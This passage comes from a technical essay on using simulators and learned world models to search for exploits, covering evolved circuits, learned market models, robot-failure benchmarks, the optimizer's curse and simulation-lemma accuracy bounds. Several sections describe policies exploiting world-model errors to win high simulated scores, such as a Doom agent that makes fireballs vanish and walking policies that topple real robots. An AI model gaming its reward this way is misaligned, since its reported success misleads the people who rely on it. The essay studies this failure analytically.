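The final circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and found that only 32 affected performance. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them still made the circuit worse. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

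In an ordinary digital simulation, a cell affects only the cells it is connected to, so those unconnected cells would do nothing. The evolved circuit would probably fail there, and a search run in that simulation would not have favored it. A more detailed simulation could include electrical interference, but it would also have to include the quirks of the particular chip, because chips of the same model differ in ways that matter to this kind of search. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto four newer chips of one model, in the same room conditions. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

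In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One of their circuits instead worked as a radio. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from nearby computers. A perfect simulation of the board would have missed this because the signal came from outside the board.

Where real trials are expensive, their cost still protects a system against exploits like these, at least until someone builds a simulator that includes the relevant physics. It offers much less protection against exploits that follow from written rules.

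### Mechanisms that come with the data

World models could capture mechanisms that nobody listed in advance. If unconnected cells affect a chip's output, recordings of that chip will show the effect, and a model trained on them might learn to predict it even if nobody knows the cause.

There is now good evidence that this can happen in markets. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural networks that had learned to predict the next message in a stock exchange's stream of orders and cancellations, with no price response programmed in. The researchers inserted a large purchase or sale, split into 100 small orders, and measured how the simulated price moved. They also ran a blind version, in which the orders went through in the simulated market but did not appear in the network's input. If the price moved much more in the ordinary version, the network itself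 must have been responding to the orders.

In all 25 combinations of five networks and five stocks, the price moved at least three times as far as in the blind version, and in 16 of them it moved more than ten times as far. A replay of historical data showed no price response, as expected. A search like Mizuta's would therefore have a price response to exploit in these learned markets, but not in a backtest.

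The price response was badly distorted, though. In real markets, a large order's effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so doubling the order raises the effect by about 40%. In the networks, the effect grew faster than that on every stock, and on AMD it was four to seventeen times too large. After a real order ends, the effect typically falls to about two-thirds of its peak fairly soon, but none of the networks showed a credible fall. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the networks' short memories, since most had a window of 500 messages and a large AMD order was spread over about 40,000. Two networks with windows of 4,000 messages did no better, but that is still far too short to settle the question.

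The results were worst for Electronic Arts, the one stock not in the training data, where the effect was roughly 25 to 100 times too large. The networks that best matched the market's ordinary statistics did not reliably have the most realistic response. Someone who checks only whether simulated prices look real, as Mizuta did with the artificial market, can easily miss this kind of error.

A model can learn a mechanism only if its training data contain examples of it. Exchange records are unusually good for this because they contain huge numbers of orders and other traders' reactions to them. Tax records contain few very unusual schemes, and inspectors may not have written down why they let one pass. Even physical data can have large gaps. For example, the training data for one audited world model for the walking robot ANYmal contained no falls.

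### How well world models reproduce failure

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether world models reproduce the ways in which robots fail. The researchers ran the same robot policies from the same starting scenes in a world model and in a reference environment, and compared the results. They tested three things:

- **Failure reason:** whether the robot chose the wrong thing to do, such as reaching for the wrong object, or failed to carry out the right one, such as dropping a cup.
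- **Failure stage:** whether the attempt broke down at the same step, such as grasping or placing.
- **Failure boundary:** whether a small change in an object's position, angle or size had the same effect on the success rate. The researchers picked pairs of similar scenes in which the reference success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, and then measured it again with new runs.

The main experiment covered 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, with five policies and seven world models. The researchers also repeated the reference runs to see how much the results varied by chance.

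| Test | Seven world models | Repeated reference runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 to 34 percentage points | 6 percentage points |
| Total error in how often each stage fails (0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible) | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Boundary pairs with the correct direction of change | 26% to 76%, depending on the model and the type of change | 95% to 100% |

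The boundary test is the most relevant to exploits, because an exploit often works only just past some threshold. In one example, a policy succeeded every time with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and failed every time at −80 degrees. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Across all the pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. A search inside such a model would find gradual changes where the real system changes abruptly, and might miss the effect of crossing a threshold.

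It isn't clear why the models do so badly. Zhang and colleagues adapted all of them to the robots with expert data, which probably contain few failures. This may have made the models too optimistic, as Hafner's team warned. But some predictions were too pessimistic. On a second set of tasks, the world model DreamDojo predicted that the robot would fail to grasp a can of soup in 98% to 100% of attempts, when it actually failed in 18% to 36%.

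These are failures of robot policies, and Zhang and colleagues did not look for exploits. Two of the three reference environments were hand-built simulators, and the boundary test used only those two. The third was a real humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes. There the best average error in the type of failure was about 9 percentage points, lower than in the main experiment, but the researchers did not repeat the real runs to measure chance variation. The results are still a reason to doubt that a world model that reproduces ordinary behaviour well also contains the unusual behaviour that an exploit needs.

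### Questions for an assessor

No test can prove that a simulator contains every relevant mechanism. An assessor can still ask some fairly specific questions.

1. **What chain of causes would the exploit need?** In Mizuta's market, a purchase raises the price, the higher price changes other traders' forecasts, and their orders keep the price up until the sale. The assessor should write out such a chain for each type of exploit that matters and check that every link exists in the simulator. This works only for mechanisms that somebody can think of.
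2. **What can the simulated agent do?** The list of permitted actions should include cancelling, waiting, splitting one action into many, and acting through several accounts or companies if real people can do these things.
3. **What lies outside the simulator's boundary?** For a circuit, this includes the power supply and nearby equipment. For a tax scheme, it includes foreign laws, banks and the officials who read the return.
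4. **Do the data show anyone trying something similar?** For a world model, the assessor needs to know whether the records include unusual actions, whether they include the system's response, and whether they continue long enough for a delayed response to appear. The model's memory has to be long enough too.
5. **How does the simulator respond to a deliberate change?** The assessor can insert an action whose real effect is known and compare the size, shape and duration of the response. A blind version like the one Nigmatulin and colleagues used shows whether a learned model is reacting at all.
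6. **Can the search rediscover known exploits?** Old tax schemes that the authorities have since closed make good test cases, provided that the simulator uses the rules of the time and that its builders did not tune it to those schemes. If the search misses them, its failure to find new ones means very little. If it finds them, the mechanisms behind those particular schemes are present, though others may still be missing.

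## Recognising loopholes that exist only in the simulator

A simulator can also contain *false loopholes*, which are exploits that work in the simulator but not on the real system, like the enormous force that Feldt's aircraft-landing controller applied. Every world model makes some wrong predictions, and a search tends to find the ones that raise its score. Researchers call this *model exploitation* when it produces a high simulated score and a low real one. Someone looking for real-world exploits wastes a real trial on each false loophole they can't recognise beforehand.

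### Why a search finds the simulator's errors

Suppose a search compares several tax schemes, none of which would save any money. The simulator's estimate of each saving has a random error with a standard deviation of a thousand dollars, and is as likely to be too low as too high. But the search keeps the scheme with the highest estimate, and that estimate is probably too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked out the average size of this overestimate for up to ten options, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, explains extends the calculation to any number $n$. In standard deviations, the average overestimate is

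$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a single error is below $x$.

| Worthless schemes compared | Average overestimate of the winner (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

A search through a million worthless schemes would therefore end with one that seems to save nearly five thousand dollars.

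The effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\hat v$ be an option's estimated value and $v$ its real value, and let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b,$$

because $w$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$ and no higher a real value. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the average error of the winner's estimate is zero or positive.

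Even when some schemes work, the false ones can outnumber them. Suppose ten schemes out of 10,000 would save $3,000 and the rest would save nothing. If the searcher shortlists every scheme estimated to save at least $3,000, the list will include about five of the real loopholes and about 13 worthless schemes. If the search expands to a million schemes but still only ten work, the list will include the same five real loopholes and about 1,350 false ones. Halving the errors in the estimates would remove nearly all the false ones.

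A world model's errors are also less evenly spread than this, because it tends to be accurate in situations that resemble its training data and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose there are 900 ordinary plans and 100 strange ones, all worthless, and the model's estimates have a standard deviation of 1 for the ordinary plans and 5 for the strange ones. The best ordinary plan will score about 3 and the best strange one about 12.5, so the search will almost always pick a strange plan. Searching in rounds makes this worse, because each round starts from the last round's winners and the search can move step by step towards an error.

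This is a particular problem for exploit search because real exploits also look strange. Most people would mistake the Q\*bert trick for a simulator error. Anyone who discards every odd result will therefore lose the real exploits too.

Averaging over many simulated runs reduces random error, but if the model has learned a wrong rule, it will repeat the mistake in every run. An error that adds the same amount to every policy's score doesn't change their ranking. But a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) implies that, if the range of possible policies is wide enough, practically any imperfect model will rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

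### Monsters that never fire

In the 1990s, researchers were already describing controllers that exploit a model's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the first clear demonstration with a learned model of a whole game. It used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across the room throw fireballs at the player, who can only move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the scenario counts as solved at an average of 750.

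The experiment began with recordings of 10,000 games played with random moves. From these recordings, one neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers and the player's move. Together the networks formed a playable copy of the game. An evolutionary search then looked for a good policy inside the copy, trying 64 candidates per generation and scoring each by its average over 16 runs. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), makes clear that the agent never trained in the real game.

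In early experiments, the agent learned to move so that in some runs the monsters never fired. If a fireball started to form, the agent's movements made it vanish. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their agent could read the world model's internal memory, which is like playing a computer game with access to the game engine's variables. The agent could therefore learn which movements pushed that memory into a state with no fireballs.

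To make such tricks harder, they adjusted the model's *temperature*. The second network predicts several possible futures, with a probability for each, and picks one at random. Temperature controls how random the pick is. When it is low, the model nearly always picks the most likely future, which at most moments is one where no monster fires. When it is high, unlikely events happen more often and fireballs fly less predictably.

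Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them over 100 real games per setting.

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random moves scored 210 in the real game and the best earlier agent on the public leaderboard scored 820.

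At a temperature of 0.10, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but no better than random in the real game. At this setting, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Every policy therefore got close to full marks, and the search could not favour policies that could dodge. Running an agent that moved at random in the model would have revealed this quickly, without using the real game. It would also have survived to the end, which should not happen in a game about dodging fireballs.

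Higher temperatures disrupt tricks that depend on the model responding in exactly the right way each time, so the agent has to learn to dodge. But with too much randomness, the agent sometimes dies in the model by chance, which makes a good policy harder to tell from a bad one. Its score in the real game fell from 1,092 at a temperature of 1.15 to 753 at 1.30, although it played more safely and its results varied much less from game to game.

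Someone choosing a temperature from the simulated scores alone would have picked 0.10, which did worst of the five in the real game. Real games were needed to find that 1.15 was better. Ha and Schmidhuber appear to have trained only one agent per setting, and the standard deviation at 1.15 was 556 steps, so the exact best temperature is uncertain, but the failure at low temperatures is much too large to be chance.

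### A walking robot and recordings without falls

The Doom recordings contained many deaths because a player who moves at random dies quickly. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) examines a case in which the recordings contained no failures. It audits the Robotic World Model, a published world model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D that predicts the state of the robot's body and joints 50 times per simulated second.

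The developers had released their code, one trained copy of the network and 200 seconds of walking recorded in a physics simulation. In the recordings, the robot always trots and never falls. Singh trained new simulators on these recordings, trained walking policies inside them, and tested the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo physics model of the robot. To check the physics model, Singh ran the developers' own walking policy in it, and the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

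Three of the rebuilt simulators accurately predicted recordings that Singh had held back from training. The policies trained in them scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in simulation, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' released simulator. In the physics model, the three high-scoring policies fell in all 80 episodes, while the low-scoring one fell in 10%.

At most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators had ended in a fall. Singh also gave them the actual motion leading up to real falls, and they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The simulators had learned what walking looks like but almost nothing about what makes a robot fall. A policy could therefore raise its score by using movements that would topple a real robot, with almost no risk of a simulated fall.

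Singh next fine-tuned the released simulator, the only one that had produced walking policies, on data from the physics model so that it would match the test conditions more closely. All 18 resulting copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them gave policies that mostly failed to walk. The three copies with the lowest short-range error were among those 13. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to ruin the simulator for training walking policies. Only two of the 18 copies had improved at 100 steps ahead, which is how far the simulator runs during policy training.

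Singh deliberately concentrated the tests around the point at which policies stopped walking, so 13 failures out of 18 is not a general failure rate. It is also unclear whether these policies were exploiting errors. Singh doesn't know why they failed, and suggests that a penalty for uncertain predictions may instead have made walking harder to learn in the fine-tuned copies.

The three rebuilt simulators are a clearer case of model exploitation, but they were trained on only about 8,000 recorded steps, or 0.13% of the 6 million that the developers reported using, and they lacked the uncertainty penalty that the newer version of the method includes. Singh, the sole author, ran the audit on a 2017 laptop with some AI assistance, and it covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. Singh did not test anything on hardware, so the "reality" in these results is another simulator. No other group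 has reproduced the results.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with a real robot arm. Video models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show success, often predicted success when the robot actually missed or dropped the object. When they trained a policy by trial and error inside such a model, the policy began to exploit these errors and its real success rate fell. They also built a model from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised, which included many missed grasps and collisions. Training inside that model improved real success rates by up to 65%. The comparison covers only two tasks, and the second model had more data as well as more examples of failure. But when both kinds of model were trained on six hours of data, the one trained on robot play still predicted missed grasps more accurately.

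False successes tend to inflate the predicted success rates of the worst policies most. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for four robot policies on three tasks, with a physics simulator as the reference. The line fitted to an ordinary world model's predictions gives a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time, and about 91% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. An exploit search usually starts with a huge number of candidates that don't work, so a bias in their favour is especially harmful.

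Model exploitation does not always occur. Spieler and Behnke compared their planning method's predicted and actual scores on the task of swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, and found only small differences. They think the method's short plans and constant replanning probably explain this. Someone who has to work out a whole scheme before trying any of it doesn't have that protection.

### Warning signs

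The most direct sign of a false loophole is a simulated score far above the real one. In Doom, a handful of real games would have been enough to show that the policy's real score was far below its simulated score (193 against 2,086). Checking for this gap requires real trials and a reliable measure of success. Policies that stood still scored fairly well on Singh's first measure because they didn't fall. Singh later replaced it with a measure of how well the robot follows commands.

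A high simulated score means less without a real one to compare it with. The Q\*bert exploit, for example, far exceeded the previous record but was genuine. Comparing an optimised policy with one that nobody tuned to the simulator is more informative. When Singh ran the developers' existing policy in a large set of simulators, the less accurate ones generally gave it lower scores, as one would expect if errors mostly reduce a policy's score. Policies trained inside the rebuilt simulators, by contrast, got higher scores than the policy from the better simulator. If a simulator gives low scores to familiar behaviour but high scores to whatever the search has just found, the new discovery probably depends on an error.

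Another sign is that the policy spends its time far from the training data. Singh measured how far each policy's simulated states and commands lay from the recordings, using the developers' policy as the baseline. The failed policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far away as the baseline, and the policy from the released simulator was 1.9 times as far. This fits the explanation that the search had moved into regions the simulator had not learned to model, but the evidence comes from only four policies. A real exploit may be just as far from ordinary behaviour, so distance is a reason to test a result rather than discard it.

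Measuring disagreement between models refines the same idea. Several networks trained on the same data tend to give similar predictions where the data are plentiful and different ones elsewhere. The released simulator has five prediction networks for this purpose, and Singh found that their disagreement ranked errors well. At 100 steps ahead, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

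However, the disagreement between the networks badly underestimated the size of the error. A well-calibrated estimate would put 68% of outcomes within one standard deviation of the prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% fell within that range. The estimate needed to be 6.6 times as large at one step and 31 times as large at 100 steps, so no single correction would fix it. One reason is that the five networks share most of their parts, which leaves them little room to disagree. Fully separate networks did better, but their error estimates were still far too small. Separate networks trained on the same recordings also have the same gaps, so they may all predict that a robot won't fall if the recordings contain no falls.

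Penalising disagreement can also create a new false solution. Singh trained one simulator on 6 million steps of physics data, including clumsy and random movement. Its five networks disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after a single step. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in building the simulator.

Some of the other checks were worse. Singh looked for a way to detect, during a rollout, when the predictions had become useless. One candidate checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. Given one useless prediction and one usable one, it picked out the useless one 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Counting the steps since the start did better, at 64%. Predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Short-range accuracy was unreliable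 too, since it ranked the 18 fine-tuned copies and the original partly in reverse.

The most successful check was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator before training a new one. The developers' walking policy never fell in the released simulator, but it fell in 39% of episodes in another that predicted the physics more accurately up to 100 steps ahead. Among the 19 simulators in the fine-tuning study, the check's results had rank correlations of about 0.8 with how well the newly trained policies walked. Singh treats this as a secondary result. All 19 simulators descend from the one the trusted policy came from, so the check may measure only how far each has moved from its ancestor. The check also tests the simulator as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular exploit is real.

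Someone can check a particular exploit by watching the simulated run for the moment when it starts to work. Ha and Schmidhuber could see fireballs going out for no reason, and Yin and colleagues describe simulated objects that duplicate themselves when a robot grasps them. Anyone who knows how solid objects behave can spot such errors. Errors are much harder to spot in a simulated market or tax office, because a real trader might also fail to react and a real inspector might also let a return through.

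## Working out how accurate the simulator must be

A simulator can contain a loophole and still be too inaccurate for a search to find it or to recognise how good it is. The usual starting point for working out the required accuracy is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It uses the error in predicting a single step to set an upper limit on the error in the value of a whole plan.

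### From errors in one step to errors in value

Suppose that a real system and its simulator have the same possible states and actions, and that each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. The lemma uses these quantities:

- $\delta$ is the *per-step error*, the largest share of probability that the simulator gives to the wrong next state, in any situation. If an inspector really approves a certain return 90% of the time and the simulator predicts 95%, the error in that situation is 0.05.
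- $\gamma$ is the discount per step, as in Dreamer.
- $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. A discount of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100. This is also the highest possible value of a policy, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $h$ after discounting.

If the simulator predicts the rewards correctly, the difference between a policy's real and simulated values is at most

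$$h(h-1)\,\delta .$$

Errors of up to $\epsilon_R$ in the predicted rewards add at most $h\,\epsilon_R$ to this.

The possible error in a plan's value grows roughly with the square of the horizon because a longer plan gives the simulator more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect more later rewards. In an undiscounted plan of ten steps, a mistake after the first step can affect nine later rewards, a mistake after the second can affect eight, and so on, for a total of 45. With a per-step error of 0.01, the value could be off by 0.45. For 20 steps the total is 190, so the value could be off by 1.9.

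The original lemma exaggerates large errors. It lets the simulator misplace another $\delta$ of the probability at every step, even after it has already misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much of the simulated and real probability still overlaps, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. With correct rewards, their limit is

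$$\frac{h(h-1)\,\delta}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

This limit cannot be tightened, because one simple case reaches it exactly. In that case, the real system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the simulated system has a probability $\delta$ at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward and that it never leaves.

With an effective horizon of 100, the two limits are as follows.

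| Per-step error | Original limit on the value error | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No policy can earn more than 100 here, so the original limit of 990 is useless. The policy that scores best in the simulator may earn less in reality than the best real policy, by up to twice the tight limit, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

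### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

A search only needs the simulator to put the plans in the right order, even if all the values are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines a simulator as exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi),$$

where $J$ is a policy's real value and $\hat J$ its simulated value. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, every imperfect simulator has such a pair, with two exceptions. One is that reality or the simulator gives every policy the same value. The other is that the two rank all policies identically.

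The proof treats policies as points on a map and their values as heights, so reality and the simulator give two landscapes over the same map. If the uphill directions differ at a point, some small step from there goes up in one landscape and down in the other, so reality and the simulator rank those two policies in opposite orders. Avoiding this requires the uphill directions to agree everywhere, and then the rankings agree too.

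For example, suppose a tax scheme has two adjustable amounts, $x$ and $y$. It saves $x+y$, but the simulator predicts $x+1.1y$. Raising $x$ by 1.05 and lowering $y$ by 1 increases the real saving by 0.05, but the simulator predicts a decrease of 0.05.

Limiting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. The theorem doesn't cover a search through a finite list of plans. A simulator may well rank such a list correctly, but nobody has found general conditions that guarantee a correct ranking.

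Few people would care about a reversal of 0.05. The paper therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts a reversal only if both gaps are larger than that. For this to happen, the simulator must misjudge the two policies by more than $2\varepsilon$ in total, which is impossible if it misjudges each by at most $\varepsilon$. Setting Lobel and Parr's limit equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*,

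$$H=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}+\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

At any effective horizon up to this length, no reversal can exceed the tolerance.

| Per-step error | Safe horizon with tolerance 0.1 | Safe horizon with tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.0001 | 32.2 | 101 |
| 0.00001 | 100.6 | 317 |

The safe horizon grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, so making the simulator ten times as accurate extends it only about threefold. DreamerV3's discount corresponds to an effective horizon of 333 steps. Guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.1 over that horizon would require a per-step error of less than one in a million.

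These figures partly reflect the theorem's use of an absolute tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 is about 1% of the highest possible value at a horizon of 10.6, but only 0.3% at a horizon of 32, so longer plans are held to a stricter relative standard. If the tolerance is instead always 1% of the highest possible value, the same algebra gives a safe horizon of 11 steps for a per-step error of 0.001 and 102 steps for 0.0001, so reducing the error tenfold makes the safe horizon about nine times longer.

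Many exploits also produce their payoff only at the end, such as a tax scheme that ends in a refund. The simulator then only needs to predict the plan's final state. With a per-step error of $\delta$, the error in the expected payoff after $n$ steps is at most a fraction $1-(1-\delta)^n$ of the largest possible payoff. For $\delta = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is 9.5%. A bound that grows with the square of the horizon is therefore too pessimistic here.

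Actual reversals can also be much smaller than the guarantee allows, and a simulator's per-step error is a poor guide to their size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes tiny examples with three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies with one adjustable setting. One simulator had a per-step error of 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66, although the guarantee allowed 8.79. Another had a smaller error of 0.64 but a reversal of 4.35. A third had an error of 0.14 and no reversals.

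### Errors that affect the decision

A simulated tax office may get every inspector's name wrong and still predict perfectly which returns will pass. The per-step error would be enormous, but a searcher wouldn't mind. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe exactly when such mistakes are harmless. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that gives each state a value, they consider the *Bellman update*

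$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big],$$

which is the expected reward $r$ for the next step from state $s$, plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that it leads to. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for all of them. Such a model can predict the wrong next states, provided that they are worth the same on average as the right ones.

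Fewer models qualify as policies or value functions are added to the set, and only a perfect model qualifies if the set is large enough. For example, a full table of probabilities for ten states and two actions has 180 numbers that can vary freely. Requiring the right updates for two sufficiently different policies and five value functions leaves at most 100 of them free, and using ten value functions leaves none.

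This is a problem for exploit search, which is supposed to try policies that nobody had in mind when they built the model. MuZero's model, for example, learns only what helps to predict rewards, results and good moves. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. In all three, the model was least accurate for the action sequences the agent was least likely to choose.

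He and his colleagues then removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's planning towards familiar moves. In the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart, planning without the policy worked somewhat, but much less well than it did with the true rules. In Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it failed completely. They also replaced MuZero's usual estimates of long-term value with random play inside the model, which made planning harder. Even so, a model that works well for its own agent may be a poor place to search for unfamiliar strategies.

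Researchers usually train and choose world models for how accurately they predict the next step, but they want models that lead to good decisions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem *objective mismatch*. To demonstrate it, they took a model of the pole-balancing task that gave a score of 176. They altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the score without making the predictions worse. The score fell to 98, while the standard measure of predictive accuracy slightly improved.

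Prediction accuracy and policy performance can also diverge without deliberate sabotage. All of Singh's fine-tuned simulators predicted the walking robot's next steps better than the original did, yet most produced policies that failed to walk. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three world models and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals.

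*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared models that had similar total error but were wrong about different things. A program had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid of 64 squares. Twelve numbers described each state, but only six of them, such as the position of the key, affected the best move. The rest described distractions. Two of the models had total errors within 1% of each other. The program succeeded 97% of the time with the model that was wrong only about the distractions, the same rate as with a perfect model, but only 37% of the time with the model that was mostly wrong about the six numbers that affected the best move.

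Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.84 with error in the six relevant numbers but only −0.25 with total error. The planner knew the true value of every state, so the experiment measures only the effect of wrong predictions about what happens next.

Wang and colleagues then changed the task so that a colour that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed. Simulators are therefore hard to certify in advance, because the details that matter depend on an exploit the searcher hasn't found yet. Using a learned model to estimate which details mattered did not work.

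### Accuracy along the exploit's own path

The per-step error in the simulation lemma is the simulator's largest error across all situations. A simulator that is perfect except in one bizarre situation can therefore have an error of 1, which shrinks the safe horizon to little more than a single step. Most learned world models are probably completely wrong somewhere, so the guarantee is of little use for them.

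A particular exploit passes through only a few situations, however. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give an exact formula for the error in the value of a policy over $n$ steps:

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\mathbb E\big[\Delta_t(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the simulator's error about the reward at step $t$ plus its error about the value of what follows. The average is over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ that occur when the policy runs on the *real* system, so predictions about situations the policy never reaches there don't affect the sum. To score an exploit correctly, a simulator therefore needs to be accurate only along the path the exploit takes in the real system.

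In practice, the simulator has to be accurate in a region somewhat wider than the path. When Lambert and colleagues trained models mainly on situations close to an expert's path, the controller learned from fewer examples. But when they included only situations very close to it, performance fell, because real runs drift off the path and the model had not learned what happens there.

The searcher also doesn't know the path beforehand, and accuracy on familiar paths may not carry over to a new one. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a model trained on data from a single finished walking policy. The model predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in a detailed physics simulator.

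Finding an exploit is harder than scoring it correctly, because the search will also turn up false loopholes. How many of these a searcher can tolerate depends on how many real tests they can run. A search that improves its plans in rounds also needs the simulator to score some half-finished plans correctly. If they all score zero, the search has no basis for choosing which to improve, even if the simulator would score the finished exploit perfectly.

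More detail can make a simulator less useful. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer three kinds of legged robot and found that the policies worked better in the real world when trained with a simpler simulation of the robots' movement. The detailed simulation ran too slowly for large-scale training, and policies trained in it adapted to inaccuracies in its physics. For exploit search too, a rough simulator that allows a million trials may be more useful than a precise one that allows a thousand.

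### Length, margin and sensitivity

How accurate the simulator must be for a given exploit depends mostly on how long the plan is, how much better it is than the alternatives, and how much small errors grow along the way.

The simulator only has to stay accurate for as long as the search relies on it. *Learning Control-Oriented World Models for Fluid-Solid Interaction* (2026) tests a model of a ball with a 50 mm radius. Within the 16 steps that its policies use for planning, the predicted position was off by 2 to 6 mm. The error grew to 8 to 19 mm by step 32, but this didn't matter because planning stopped at step 16. Over those 16 steps, the model also ranked slightly different versions of a plan mostly correctly. As in Dreamer, a critic estimated the rewards beyond step 16, and the policy failed without it.

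**Margin.** If plan 1 scores higher than plan 2 in the simulator, it is certain to be better in reality when

$$\hat J_1-\hat J_2>\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are the largest possible errors in the two estimates. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) derives a similar condition for plans that aim to get as close as possible to a goal. Suppose a scheme appears to save $50,000, with an error of at most $20,000. It definitely beats doing nothing, which saves exactly zero. But if a second scheme appears to save $45,000 with the same possible error, either one could be better.

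*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that the condition is stricter than necessary when the two errors are similar, because shared errors cancel out. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two almost equal plans, and that even the largest possible error can leave every policy's value correct.

A simulator can be less accurate and still find an exploit with a large payoff than one with a marginal payoff. The Q\*bert trick scored about 40 times the previous record, so a simulator could have underestimated its score by 90% and still ranked it first. Finding a trading strategy that earns slightly more than its costs requires a much more accurate simulator.

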